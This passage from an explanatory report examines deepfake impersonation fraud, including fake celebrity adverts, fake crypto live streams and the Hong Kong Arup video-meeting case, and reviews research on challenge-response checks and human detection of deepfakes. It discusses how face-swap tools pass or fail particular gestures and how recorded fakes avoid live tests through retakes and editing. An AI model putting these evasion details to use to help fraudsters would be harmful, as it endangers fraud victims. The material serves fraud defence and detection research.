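Fraudsters also approach charities directly. GB News' *Miriam Margolyes, 83, issues stern warning to Mark Zuckerberg* reports that somebody used a fake Facebook account in the actress's name to try to get money from a charity she supports. The report does not mention a video, but a charity would have good reason to answer a message from a famous supporter. The emails in Mirren's name instead mentioned a genuine charity, Look For The Stars, to seem authentic.

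An organisation can more easily disown a fake offer or appeal if it never makes real ones. The Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Scam warning* says that it has no financial aid programmes, grants or prize draws for private individuals, so anyone who reads it can dismiss every such offer in the foundation's name, however good the video. A charity that raises money through filmed appeals cannot issue such a simple denial. Christopher Benek, a Miami pastor interviewed by the Miami Herald, wants churches to tell people not to give money to someone just because that person is in the church and asks for it. That advice would stop many frauds, but a congregation strictly following it would also refuse some of its church's genuine collections.

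## Why a live caller can be tested and a recording cannot

The target of a fake live call can question the caller, which a viewer of a recorded endorsement cannot do, and one question may be enough to expose the fake. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages and then a phone call from somebody posing as the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, and the caller said he was using an unfamiliar number because the deal he wanted to discuss was confidential. According to *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024), the executive heard something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly.

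A better voice clone would not have helped the fraudster, because he did not know the answer. The executive had improvised a challenge-response check, a test in which the verifier makes an unpredictable request and judges the response. Researchers have designed checks that test the picture or the sound instead of the caller's knowledge. The verifier asks the caller to do something that is easy for a person but hard for deepfake software to reproduce, such as pressing a finger into one cheek. The verifier then checks that the caller did it and looks for faults in the picture.

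The request in the check needs to be unpredictable, because fraudsters could otherwise prepare a response in advance. The check also needs a time limit. If fraudsters had an hour to respond, they could use slower and better software, then edit out the faults.

### Why unusual movements expose a face swap

For every frame from the fraudster's webcam, live face-swap software finds the face, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, redraws the face as the target's and blends the result onto the fraudster's head. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) reports that a video call needs about 15 frames per second to look live. At that rate, the software has to finish a frame roughly every 67 milliseconds.

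Each step works best on pictures like those used in training, which mostly show a face looking roughly forwards. A hand over one eye hides some of the landmarks. Software that does not recognise the hand as a separate object may draw the celebrity's skin over it, so the fingers seem to vanish into the face. Fast movement can also make the false face flicker, because most tools generate each frame with little reference to earlier ones.

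The maker of a recording can avoid most of these problems by choosing a script in which nobody touches their face or turns away. A one-minute clip of a presenter looking into the camera and talking about money is close to ideal for this.

### The first challenge-response checks

Mirsky (2022), in *DF-Captcha*, proposed a "deepfake Turing test" for calls. The paper's title refers to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. When a call seems suspicious, an app plays the caller a recorded request that suits the type of call and the caller's surroundings. Mirsky's suggested requests included folding an ear, spilling water and dropping an object. The app finds the few frames that should show the response and compares them with footage of other people doing the same thing. It then shows the user its verdict and the clip, so the user can check the evidence and ask for another test.

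The early evidence was limited. Mirsky animated a single photograph at 35 frames per second and showed screenshots of the picture breaking down during a few of the tasks, but did not measure how often the test would fail.

Two months later, *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) described a check that requires no action from the caller. The verifier briefly displays a shape on the shared screen. A real caller's corneas reflect the shape, and software searches for it in the image of the iris. Deepfake software generates the eyes from what it has learned about the target, so the shape should be missing. In the researchers' recordings, the reflections in real eyes matched the shape, while eyes generated by two popular tools showed almost no correlation with it.

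Guo and colleagues recorded only two people, who sat about 30 centimetres from the screen. They calculated that at that distance a pattern 14.5 centimetres high would produce a reflection of about 16 by 16 pixels. Their formula gives only about 4 by 4 at 60 centimetres, a more comfortable distance from a laptop. They also recognised that a fraudster who knew the shape could draw it into the false eyes. They recommended changing the shape at random or displaying text such as the date and time, although text would be hard to read in so few pixels.

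Mittal and colleagues ran the first large test of physical requests. They filmed 47 people doing eight tasks, including turning the head, sticking out the tongue and covering the face with a hand. They then used three deepfake tools to make the participants impersonate one another, producing about 56,000 videos, nearly all of them fake. Forty-three other people judged a sample of the videos.

Mittal and colleagues measured the results by AUC, the chance that a judge or detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human judges reached 0.886 and the researchers' own software 0.801. Two existing detectors did little better than guessing on the same material.

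Covering the face with a hand exposed the fakes most reliably. A flashing light was a poor test because it made real faces look odd too. In the automated scoring, failure to reproduce the action counted for about three times as much as loss of picture quality. A verifier should therefore check whether the finger touched the cheek before looking at the skin around it.

Mittal and colleagues also built a stronger fake of the kind a fraudster might make of a celebrity. They trained it for about three weeks on varied footage and added a component that recognises objects in front of the face. It handled several of the tasks, especially those that covered the face, so the researchers set four tasks in a row. The fake's average fault score rose with each task, reaching close to 90 per cent. People in the main experiment could tell fakes from real videos at a score of only about 37 per cent.

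### Voices, vibrations and gaze

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, applied the idea to cloned voices and set four conditions for a response. It must sound realistic, sound like the same person as before, contain the requested task and begin within about a second. The second condition would expose a fraudster who, when asked to sing, switched off the voice software, sang and switched it on again, because the voice would change. Coughing, clapping and whistling are weaker tests because they reveal little or nothing about whose voice it is, so a fraudster can still switch off the software without being noticed.

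Yasur and colleagues recorded 20 volunteers and converted their responses into other people's voices. Their system classified between 91 and 100 per cent of the responses correctly, depending on the task. The best ordinary detector managed 71 per cent on normal speech at a similar false-alarm rate. They did not test the time limit. They note that the system must interact with the fake, so it protects only against fakes made in real time.

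More recent methods use the live connection in other ways. In *Shaking the Fake* (2024), Xie and Luo made the caller's phone vibrate in a random pattern. The vibration slightly blurs the camera's image of a real face, but a generated face does not blur to match. In tests with 15 participants, their system was right more than 95 per cent of the time and took under five seconds, although the calling app needs control of the phone's motor and camera. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz estimate where on the screen the caller is looking. People's gaze follows the conversation in ways that a deepfake does not reproduce, and the verifier's software has access to what is on the screen.

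None of these methods works on a recorded advert, because a phone cannot shake the camera after filming has ended, and the eyes in the recording cannot follow someone who watches it later.

### The Brno experiment

The GOTCHA researchers made their fakes from footage they had already recorded. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested fakes during live sessions at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic. Six volunteers each completed six sessions with their own face and twelve with somebody else's, for a total of 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks.

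Half of the attacks used DeepFaceLive, which runs a model already trained on one person. Anyone can download such models for some public figures. The other half used FaceFusion, which the researchers supplied with four photographs of each person. The researchers matched each of the 24 identities to the volunteer's gender and ethnic group because a mismatch often spoils the swap. The swapped picture entered the session through a virtual camera, a program the computer treats as an ordinary webcam.

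In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then made five to nine gestures in random order. One program checked that the volunteer made each gesture in time. A second program scored the picture. It was a passive detector, which classifies a video as real or fake without asking the speaker to do anything. Its training data included no fakes from either tool.

The detector's AUC was 0.878 when the volunteers sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores across the gestures. This means that, given a random genuine session and a random attack, the detector ranks them in the wrong order about 12 per cent of the time using the still segment and about 1 per cent using the gestures.

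Some of this gain may come from watching for longer. The still segment lasted only two seconds, while the gesture score averaged at least five further stretches of video, and averaging removes some of the random error in any one stretch. Firc and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the whole procedure, so they do not separate the two effects. Their results for each kind of gesture show much smaller differences:

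| Request | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sit still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Do two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six volunteers, most of these differences could be due to chance. In the clearest one, the detector did worse when volunteers using FaceFusion covered part of their face than when they sat still, with an AUC of 0.840 against 0.910. Covering part of the face had been the most effective request in GOTCHA. FaceFusion ran with an optional mask that leaves hands and other objects out of the swap, which probably explains the result, but the researchers did not test it without the mask. They also made eight such comparisons without adjusting for the number, so even this finding is tentative.

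Response time also helped separate genuine sessions from deepfakes. The typical genuine volunteer took 3.1 seconds to pass, compared with 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. Time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. It separated them best when volunteers covered their faces, so FaceFusion still took longer to pass even though it rendered hands more convincingly. These times include the delay from the face-swap software and the virtual camera, and would change with a faster computer. The researchers excluded sessions that ran out of time and did not count them.

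The full system, which combined the detector's scores with a requirement to complete every gesture, judged 94.4 per cent of the sessions correctly. It missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 per cent). Rejecting genuine callers would matter more in ordinary use because most callers are genuine. If ten callers in a thousand were impostors, a system with these error rates would catch nearly all ten but also reject about 110 honest people. A bank opening accounts could give those people another way to prove who they are, but someone checking that a caller is really their friend or manager would soon stop using a system that was wrong so often.

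The volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group, and two tools cannot represent everything a fraudster might use. The experiment supports using random gestures to strengthen a detector, but it does not provide a permanent list of good gestures.

### What the viewer of a recording loses

Firc and colleagues observe that a deepfake made in advance cannot respond to an arbitrary instruction. This exposes a fake on a call, because a real person would respond. It does not help viewers identify a fake advert, because a genuine recording of Martin Lewis could not respond to them either.

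A viewer cannot set a time limit either, and cannot tell from the finished video whether it took a minute or a month to make. Yasur and colleagues imposed their time limit partly to stop callers from switching to slower software that processes a whole recording at once. The maker of an advert can use such software freely. Mittal and colleagues add that an impostor who knows the task in advance can remove faults with professional video editing methods, which nobody can realistically do during a call.

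The Ferrari question would fail even if the celebrity in a recording could hear it. The question relied on a book that the executive and Vigna had discussed in private. A viewer has no private history with Lewis or Musk, and a fraudster can look up anything the viewer knows about them from television.

The viewer of a recording also loses the chance to call back. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023), in *Discussion Paper*, recommend checks outside the call, such as tracing where it came from or finding out whether the real person is on a call at that moment. The Ferrari executive could have hung up and rung Vigna's usual number. A viewer rarely has such a number for a celebrity, and the advert may supply one that leads to the fraudsters, as it did for Kate.

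Many of these adverts lead to a live conversation, but a challenge-response check does not help at that stage because the fraudsters use the fake celebrity only in the recording, where nobody can test it. The two "bond traders" who rang Karen did not claim to be Starmer or Lewis. They had no false face or cloned voice to expose, and could have touched their noses or sung a tune if she had asked.

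### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that each request on a live call exposes a fake with probability *d*, and that the requests are independent, so passing one does not change the chance of passing the next. The fake then passes *k* requests with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. If *d* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration and not taken from an experiment, half of all fakes pass one request, a quarter pass two and 12.5 per cent pass three.

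A viewer can't make requests of a recording, so *k* is 0. As long as *d* is less than 1, raising to the power of 0 gives 1, so the recording always passes this test, however poor the software that made it. A viewer may still notice a fault but can't provoke one.

The maker of a recording can also throw away bad attempts. Suppose only one take in five is convincing. A live impostor has one take and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Somebody who records ten independent takes gets at least one convincing take with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. With 21 takes, the probability passes 99 per cent.

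Editing helps even more than repetition. Suppose a clip consists of six short shots, each with an even chance of looking right. All six look right in a single take only 1.6 per cent of the time. If the maker records ten takes and uses the best version of each shot, the chance of a clean clip is about 99.4 per cent. Live impostors can also try again, but only on a new call, and each failure may lose them a victim or alert the company they are targeting.

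Both calculations assume that the requests are independent, which is often false. If two requests test the same weakness, a tool that passes the first will probably pass the second. Suppose half of all fraudsters use a tool that handles hands perfectly and the other half use one that always fails. One request to cover the face exposes half of the fakes, as before, but three such requests also expose only half, so 50 per cent survive instead of 12.5. More fakes survive than the simple formula predicts whenever some are better than others at the whole set of tasks, even if the difference is less extreme.

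A verifier who relied on three different ways of covering the face would have gained little against FaceFusion. Mixing head turns, facial expressions and a question about shared memories is safer, because a fraudster would need a different solution for each. Extra requests also make genuine callers more likely to fail. If they fail each request 4 per cent of the time, about 11.5 per cent of them will fail at least one of three independent requests.

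Takes are not fully independent either. If a voice clone has the wrong accent, all ten takes will have it. But makers can learn from each attempt and change the script or the software, so they may need fewer takes than the formula gives. They can misjudge which take is best, but they can also test several versions on the public and keep paying to run the one that works.

### What a recording leaves behind

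A recording has its own weaknesses because it lasts. A platform can scan an advert before releasing it, and other people can examine it for as long as they like afterwards. A live call often leaves nothing to examine unless somebody recorded it, and the target must judge it while the fraudster is talking.

According to Frankovits and Mirsky, deepfakes are much harder to detect on a call because the software has to keep up with the conversation on an ordinary phone or laptop, and compression removes some of the traces that detectors look for. Most defences in 2023 were designed for finished files, but the two researchers expected any method that relies on faults in the picture to stop working as deepfakes improved. Regardless of how well current detectors work on recordings, a platform has more time to run them than the target of a call does.

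Investigators can also compare a recording with its source, as Full Fact did with the altered Farage video. Better lip-sync software would not remove this evidence, because the original would still exist. When the whole scene is generated, there is no original to compare, but investigators can check facts that the scene implies, such as whether Bailey had ever appeared on *Question Time*.

Some newer methods compare a video with physical conditions at the time of filming. Mains electricity alternates about 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country, and the exact rate drifts slightly. Electric lights flicker with it, which a camera can record. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) tests whether the flicker in a video fits its claimed time and place. Finding a flicker does not show that a video is real, because generated videos contain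 one of similar strength. But where the method could recover the signal, it perfectly separated recordings with true times from those with false times or no mains signal (an AUC of 1). Two AI recreations of a scene from a country with a 50-hertz supply flickered at 60 hertz.

This check is of limited use against fake endorsements. Most adverts do not give a precise time of filming, and a lip-sync over real footage would probably keep the real flicker in most of the picture.

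*Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) proposes that speakers film genuine videos with an object in view that displays moiré fringes, the bands that appear when fine patterns overlap. The bands move in a precise way as the speaker or camera moves, and software checks that the two movements agree. Current video generators do not reproduce this motion accurately. A celebrity could use such an object to prove that a video is real, but its absence would count against a video only if the celebrity always used one. Fraudsters could still alter older footage, and they might also alter only the mouth in a protected video, leaving the valid pattern untouched.

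The simplest response to a recorded fake is a public denial. Mike Schmitz showed his subscribers the fakes of himself, and one warning could reach all his followers. The target of a fake call usually has to discover the fraud alone, because nobody else knows about the call.

All of these responses take time, and adverts can do most of their damage quickly. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined about half a million records of illegal content that five platforms removed in 2024. Removal took days to weeks after posting, and sometimes as long as a year. In their simulation of a network of about 10,000 accounts, removing illegal posts within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw them. Removing them after a couple of weeks, a typical delay on most of the platforms, made almost no difference.

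The researchers found that the share of posts still online after time *t* roughly follows *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time before removal. About 87 per cent of posts are still up after one day if the average is seven days, but fewer than 2 per cent are if it is six hours. The study covers illegal content in general, and its simulated posts spread when users share them. Paid adverts can reach people without being shared, so a delay of a few hours may do even more harm in their case.

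The viewer is therefore at the greatest disadvantage in the first minutes, before anyone else has examined the video. In many investment scams, the viewer only has to leave a phone number in that time, and once an agent has the number, removing the advert no longer protects that person. Some victims have longer before an agent calls. Karen had days, but she thought the adverts were news and had no reason to look for a denial.

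## Recordings presented as live streams, calls or personal messages

Some fraudsters play a recording in settings where people expect a live person, such as a broadcast of a company event or a video meeting. The victim thinks the person on screen is live and could respond. To maintain this impression, the fraudster has to keep anyone from asking for a response or make the lack of one seem normal.

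### Live streams

On 15 October 2026, Tesla presented a "flying" version of its Roadster in Texas. According to *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna* (Colliander, 2026), fraudsters started a YouTube stream at the same time, imitating the company's own broadcast. A deepfake of Elon Musk promised to double any cryptocurrency viewers sent, and the screen showed a QR code and the addresses of the wallets (cryptocurrency accounts) to pay into.

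Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, reports in *Consumer Protection Tuesday* that the audience exceeded 500,000 and that hundreds of its customers tried to send money to the fraudsters in about two hours. It says its software stopped about 91 per cent of that money, or $4.7 million, from leaving their accounts. Coinbase has not said how much got through, but Colliander calculates that the remaining 9 per cent would be about $465,000. Any payments viewers made from accounts elsewhere would add to that.

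If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, the customers tried to send more than $5,000 each on average and made up fewer than one in 500 of the reported audience. A stream like this can make a lot of money by persuading very few of its viewers.

A suspicious viewer might have used the chat to ask Musk to say an unusual word or read out a comment. It is unclear whether this stream had a working chat. *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes an earlier YouTube stream that ran for more than seven hours on 18 June 2024. The fraudsters had disabled comments, and only a moderator account named "Elon Musk" could post. The account claimed in the chat that viewers had already received hundreds of bitcoins.

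The video was a 200-second loop of altered footage from a Tesla event. The script appeared to come from a language model, and the fake Musk read some of its headings aloud, including "Q & A sessions", although nobody could ask a question. Anyone who watched for four minutes could have seen the speech start again and realized it was a recording, but the script urged people to act quickly, and those who left to scan the QR code would have missed the repeat.

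Closing the chat also stopped viewers from warning one another, which probably mattered more than stopping their questions. Even the real Musk could not answer most viewers of a popular stream, so an unanswered question would be almost no evidence of a fake, but a comment saying "this is a scam" could warn others without a reply from him. One person raised the alarm at 2:22 p.m. on a separate chat server for fans of the YouTube channel, but the stream continued until 9:33 p.m.

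The channel normally showed video games. It kept its 420,000 subscribers and YouTube verification tick when somebody renamed it "Tesla" and hid its old videos. DFRLab could not establish whether the owner had taken part. The fraudsters' wallets received $50,537 around the time of the stream. During the broadcast, the fraudsters replaced some of the wallets with new ones. DFRLab thinks they did this to hide that money was only coming in, since anyone can look up a wallet's transactions and see that nobody has received double.

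Fraudsters can also use genuine live footage. Florida Media Now's *Elon Musk Deep Fake Hits The Internet During Starship Launch* (2024) reports that several dozen YouTube channels carried SpaceX's real broadcast of a rocket launch that month, then switched smoothly to a video of Musk promoting cryptocurrency to a crowd a few minutes before lift-off. A viewer who had already confirmed that the footage was live would have had little reason to check again.

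### How many people watch a fake stream

On 28 October 2025, a channel called NVIDIA Live showed a deepfake of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while the real Huang was giving a keynote. The fake Huang said he was postponing the main talk "for just a moment" to announce a "crypto mass adoption event", which explained why he was not talking about chips. Tom's Hardware's *Fake Nvidia GTC stream hosting deepfake Jensen Huang crypto scam* (2025) reports that the fake stream had 95,000 viewers at one point, while the official stream had 12,000. The fake stream was also the top result in YouTube searches for the event.

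PC Gamer's *A fake livestream featuring an AI-generated, crypto-promoting Jensen Huang* (2025) reports that the fake stream had nearly 100,000 viewers and the official one about 20,000. PC Gamer and TechSpot (2025) both rely on the journalist Dylan Martin, who posted the viewer counts that YouTube displayed during the event. His posts are good evidence of those counts but not of how many people were watching, and TechSpot says some of the viewers were probably bots. PC Gamer says it was unclear whether anyone had lost money.

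DFRLab had the same suspicion about the 2024 Musk stream, whose displayed audience peaked at 81,000. Its researchers took a screenshot every minute and used software to read the viewer count from each of the 223 images. The count rose and fell by as many as 20,000 viewers at once, which suggests that somebody was switching bots on and off. Bots have to stay connected to count as viewers, so a large false audience can be expensive. The fraudsters may still pay for one because a high count helps a stream rise in YouTube's recommendations, where one DFRLab researcher found this one.

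The same doubt applies to the audience of 500,000 in the Coinbase case. The attempted payments are firmer evidence, because Coinbase could see them in its customers' accounts.

Arntz (2026), in *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto*, explains that the transfers looked authorised because customers had logged in and approved them personally. Coinbase's models instead checked for signs of a fake giveaway, such as newly created wallets. When they flagged a transfer, an AI agent explained how such frauds work and questioned the offer, so the customer could discuss it before paying. The fake Musk was a recording and could not have answered the agent, but no answer was needed because customers had already been persuaded to open the app.

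### Video meetings

In the most expensive case of this kind, the fraudsters impersonated company staff rather than a celebrity. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee joined a video conference with several apparent colleagues and then sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to the fraudsters. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* reports that everyone else on the call was a fake version of a real person. The police did not name the company, but Arup later confirmed that it was the victim, according to South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

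Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports a statement by Baron Chan, a senior officer in the police cybercrime bureau, that the fraudsters in this case had recorded the videos in advance. In June 2024, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, confirmed that "there was actually no interaction between the informant and the fraudster" in the meeting. On this account, the case does not show, as people often claim, that fraudsters can hold a conversation while impersonating several people at once. The police believe that the fraudsters made the recording from video and speech of the financial officer downloaded from the internet.

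In the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* reports that the employee was asked for a brief self-introduction but had no other chance to interact. A recording can easily simulate this exchange if the fake officer asks for an introduction, pauses for the reply and then continues regardless of what was said. The employee would probably have remembered taking part in a conversation.

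Almost any question, even "Can you hear me?", would have exposed the recording. The employee could also have asked the officer to cover part of his face, as a police inspector later recommended, but a simple question would have been enough.

The fraudsters posed as busy senior executives, whom a junior colleague would be reluctant to interrupt or question. The fake officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions, then ended it abruptly and continued by instant message, where the fraudster could answer questions without showing a face. The employee made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, and discovered the fraud only after contacting the UK headquarters.

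Silence after a direct question is much stronger evidence of a recording in a small meeting than on a stream. If a genuine financial officer would ignore such a question one time in 20, perhaps because of a bad connection, and a recording always ignores it, silence is 20 times as likely from a recording. An employee who had put the chance of fraud at 10 per cent should now put it at about 69 per cent. On a stream, a genuine Musk might answer one viewer in 10,000, so silence is almost as likely from him as from a recording, and a viewer who began at 10 per cent should stay there. These rates are only illustrative, but the gap between them would have to be far smaller for a question to be as good a test on a stream as in a meeting.

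The Arup employee could also have asked the question of the others on the call. A broken microphone could plausibly explain why one executive didn't answer, but not why four or five didn't.

The Standard says that the fraudsters also used one-to-one video calls with staff in Hong Kong, but it is unclear whether those were recordings too. In a second Hong Kong case, in May 2024, a fraudster posing as a financial officer held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of a trading company and told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million. The police believe that he also played altered video during the call, which would mean that a recording can pass as a live call even in a fairly long meeting.

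Hong Kong's figures also suggest that the setting matters. By the end of May 2024, the police knew of 21 online deepfake clips impersonating officials or celebrities, and had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. The comparison is rough, because platforms removed the clips, some victims may not have come forward, and a company employee has access to far more money than most viewers. But the Arup employee had accepted an invitation to a meeting and expected to receive orders there, while people who saw the clips had no such expectation.

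### Personal messages

In celebrity romance fraud, the fraudster pretends to be a famous person who has fallen in love with a fan. One fraudster, posing as Steve Burton, an actor in the American soap opera *General Hospital*, took about $80,000 from a woman. The fraudster talked to her by text and showed her Burton's face in recorded clips.

The scammer can answer the victim's questions by text at any hour, but she can't tell from text who is writing. Sending a recorded clip in the middle of the conversation adds a face and voice she knows from television. The clip can't respond to her, but she can easily take the person in it to be the person who has been writing. The fake Jennifer LeClaire who addressed Sergio by name worked similarly, because a greeting by name makes a recording seem like part of a conversation.

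The fan could have asked for a clip in which Burton touched his ear and said a word of her choice. Unlike a closed stream, the chat let her make such a request, but it did not let her set a time limit. The fraudster could have said that Burton was filming until the evening and spent the afternoon making the clip, so even a good clip would have been weak evidence that she was talking to Burton.

A fan would have learned more from a refusal to film a short video than from a recording. A man who writes to her every day can presumably spare ten seconds to film himself, so repeated excuses should count against him. But the fraudster can give excuses that are more plausible in a romance than in a business meeting, such as a jealous manager or a need for secrecy. The fan may also feel that asking for proof would insult someone she loves.

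Asking about a shared memory, which exposed the fake Ferrari call, is a poor test here. The fan never knew the real Burton, so the fan's only memories of "Burton" come from chatting with the fraudster, who can answer questions about them.

Relatives can guard against impersonation by agreeing on a secret codeword in person before any fraud begins, but a fan can only agree on one with whoever is writing to her, who may be the fraudster. Experts quoted in *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* (2026) recommend such a codeword. The article describes a man who received an AI-made voice message in which his father seemed to ask urgently for HK$1 million. The voice and manner of speaking matched his father's, and after repeated requests the son had sent all his savings, HK$10 million.

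### Live and recorded as a scale

Fraudsters either finish a piece of video before the victim sees it or generate it as she watches, so each piece is either recorded or live. But an encounter can include both video and text, and what matters to the victim is how soon the face on screen can react to what she says, which varies by degree.

Nothing the victim said could change the picture in the adverts, the looped Musk stream or, according to the police, the Arup meeting. The fraudster in the Burton case could make a new clip to fit the conversation within hours or days. A live face swap cuts that delay to a fraction of a second.

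How live an encounter feels does not reliably show where it falls on this scale. The Arup meeting felt like a conversation among colleagues, but its video was as fixed as an advert's. A clip sent by message is obviously a recording, but it may have been made in reply to something the fan wrote that morning. A recording presented as a live call is also easier to expose than an honest-looking advert, because people expect a caller to answer them and can notice when he does not.

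The middle of the scale will probably shrink as video software gets faster. A fraudster who needs an afternoon to make a clip has to invent an excuse for the delay, but a delay of a minute can pass for a slow reply. Once the delay falls to about a second, the exchange of clips becomes a live call, and the victim can test it as they would any other live call.

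## What people and software can tell from the video itself

Viewers cannot question the person in an advert, but they can look for signs that the video is fake, as can software. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested both viewers and software on videos from recent generators. Its subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its results.

### The DF26 test of human viewers

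The researchers started with 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, in a studio interview or at an official event. A language model described each clip, and seven video generators made new clips from the descriptions. Four of the generators are commercial services, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Grok Imagine 1.0. The researchers also used the other three, which anyone can download, to animate the first frame of each real clip. Altogether they made 2,420 fakes.

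The descriptions covered only what was visible, such as clothes and lighting, so the fakes made from them don't have to resemble a particular person. A fake endorsement has to look like the person it imitates, so it is more like the clips that started from a real frame.

About 118 volunteers (estimated from the timing of sessions), mostly students at technical universities, judged the clips in 232 sessions. In each session, a volunteer labelled 30 clips as real or fake. Half were fake, but the researchers did not tell the volunteers this. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, and volunteers could replay each one up to ten times. The clips came from DF26 and two other recent collections, which contain mainly face swaps, lip-syncs and animated faces.

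| Collection | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% |

The volunteers labelled 52.6 per cent of the fakes as fake, along with 24 per cent of the real DF26 clips. Shykula and colleagues describe the first figure as barely above chance, but the baseline should be about 24 per cent rather than 50, because volunteers who could not tell real from fake would label both kinds of clip as fake equally often. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the volunteers would be right 64.3 per cent of the time.

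The subtitle is accurate for one generator, though. Volunteers recognised as fake only 25.2 per cent of the clips that LTX 2.3 had animated from a real first frame, about the same rate at which they mistook real clips for fakes. LTX 2.3 is free to download and took about three minutes per clip on a single data-centre graphics processor. Volunteers had the most success with Grok Imagine, recognising 76.5 per cent of its clips. The figure for each generator is based on just over 100 answers, but the gap between them is far too large to be due to chance.

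The test conditions make it hard to say how well people would spot deepfakes in actual adverts. Five silent seconds give a viewer less evidence than a one-minute advert with a voice. But the volunteers knew that some clips were fake and had only to judge them, unlike somebody scrolling through Facebook.

### Sound and suspicion

Earlier experiments give very mixed results. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy for video was 57.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 47.8 to 66.6). The interval includes 50 per cent, so participants may have done no better than guessing. The average also depends heavily on which fakes the researchers chose.

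In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,901 American undergraduates ten-second clips of strangers, half of them deepfakes from a collection released around 2020. The students correctly identified 50 per cent of the fakes and 75 per cent of the real clips, almost the same as in DF26. Older fakes can therefore be as hard to recognise as new ones, so the DF26 figures alone do not show that people are getting worse at spotting deepfakes.

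People do much better in some studies where the clips have sound. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people in person with clips that had a false voice, a false face or both. The 31 participants with ordinary hearing were right 88.0 per cent of the time. When only the sound was fake, they recognised 90.3 per cent of the fakes, compared with 41.2 per cent for deaf participants who did not use cochlear implants. The clips did not include wholly generated scenes like those in DF26, so sound may explain only part of the difference between the two studies.

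Better voice cloning could remove some of this advantage. In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants correctly identified 87 per cent of fake videos of presidents and 85 per cent of real ones. In another experiment, with improved fakes, participants identified 83 per cent of those voiced by an actor but 72 per cent of those with a computer-generated voice.

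Participants in all these experiments knew they were judging whether videos were real. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues instead told 2,016 Americans that they would be rating how people communicate. The researchers waited until participants had watched two clips before explaining deepfakes and asking whether the people in the clips were real. Participants were right 51 per cent of the time and accepted about 72 per cent of the fakes. Lovato and colleagues compare this with 66 per cent accuracy in an experiment by Groh and colleagues, who used the same collection of videos but asked people to look for fakes. The two experiments also recruited people differently, so suspicion may not explain the whole gap.

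The youngest adults in that study, aged 18 to 29, were the most accurate. Most participants in DF26 and *Is this real?* were students of about that age, so these studies may overstate how well someone Karen's age would do.

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed some British participants a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise among four real clips of him, and showed others five real clips. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 32.9 per cent of the first group and 34.1 per cent of the second said yes, which is no detectable difference.

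A third group was warned that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6 per cent picked only the deepfake, while nearly half picked more than one clip, so the warning also led people to suspect real videos. Among those who picked just one clip, roughly two in five were right, about twice the rate expected by chance. People can evidently see signs of a good deepfake when they look for them, but most will not notice them unprompted.

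### Whether it helps to know the speaker

Most people who see a fake Martin Lewis have watched the real one for years, but there is only weak evidence that this familiarity helps them notice when his face or manner is wrong. In the Tom Cruise experiment, participants who were more familiar with the actor were no better at finding the deepfake.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, familiarity with the person shown made the 24 participants more likely to accept both real and fake clips as real, and may have slightly improved their judgement overall. They accepted 31.9 per cent of fakes of famous people, compared with 20.4 per cent of fakes of actors they had just seen for the first time. They also accepted 90.4 per cent of real clips of famous people, compared with 71.8 per cent for the unfamiliar actors. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, these rates give an accuracy of 79 per cent for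 famous people and 76 per cent for the actors.

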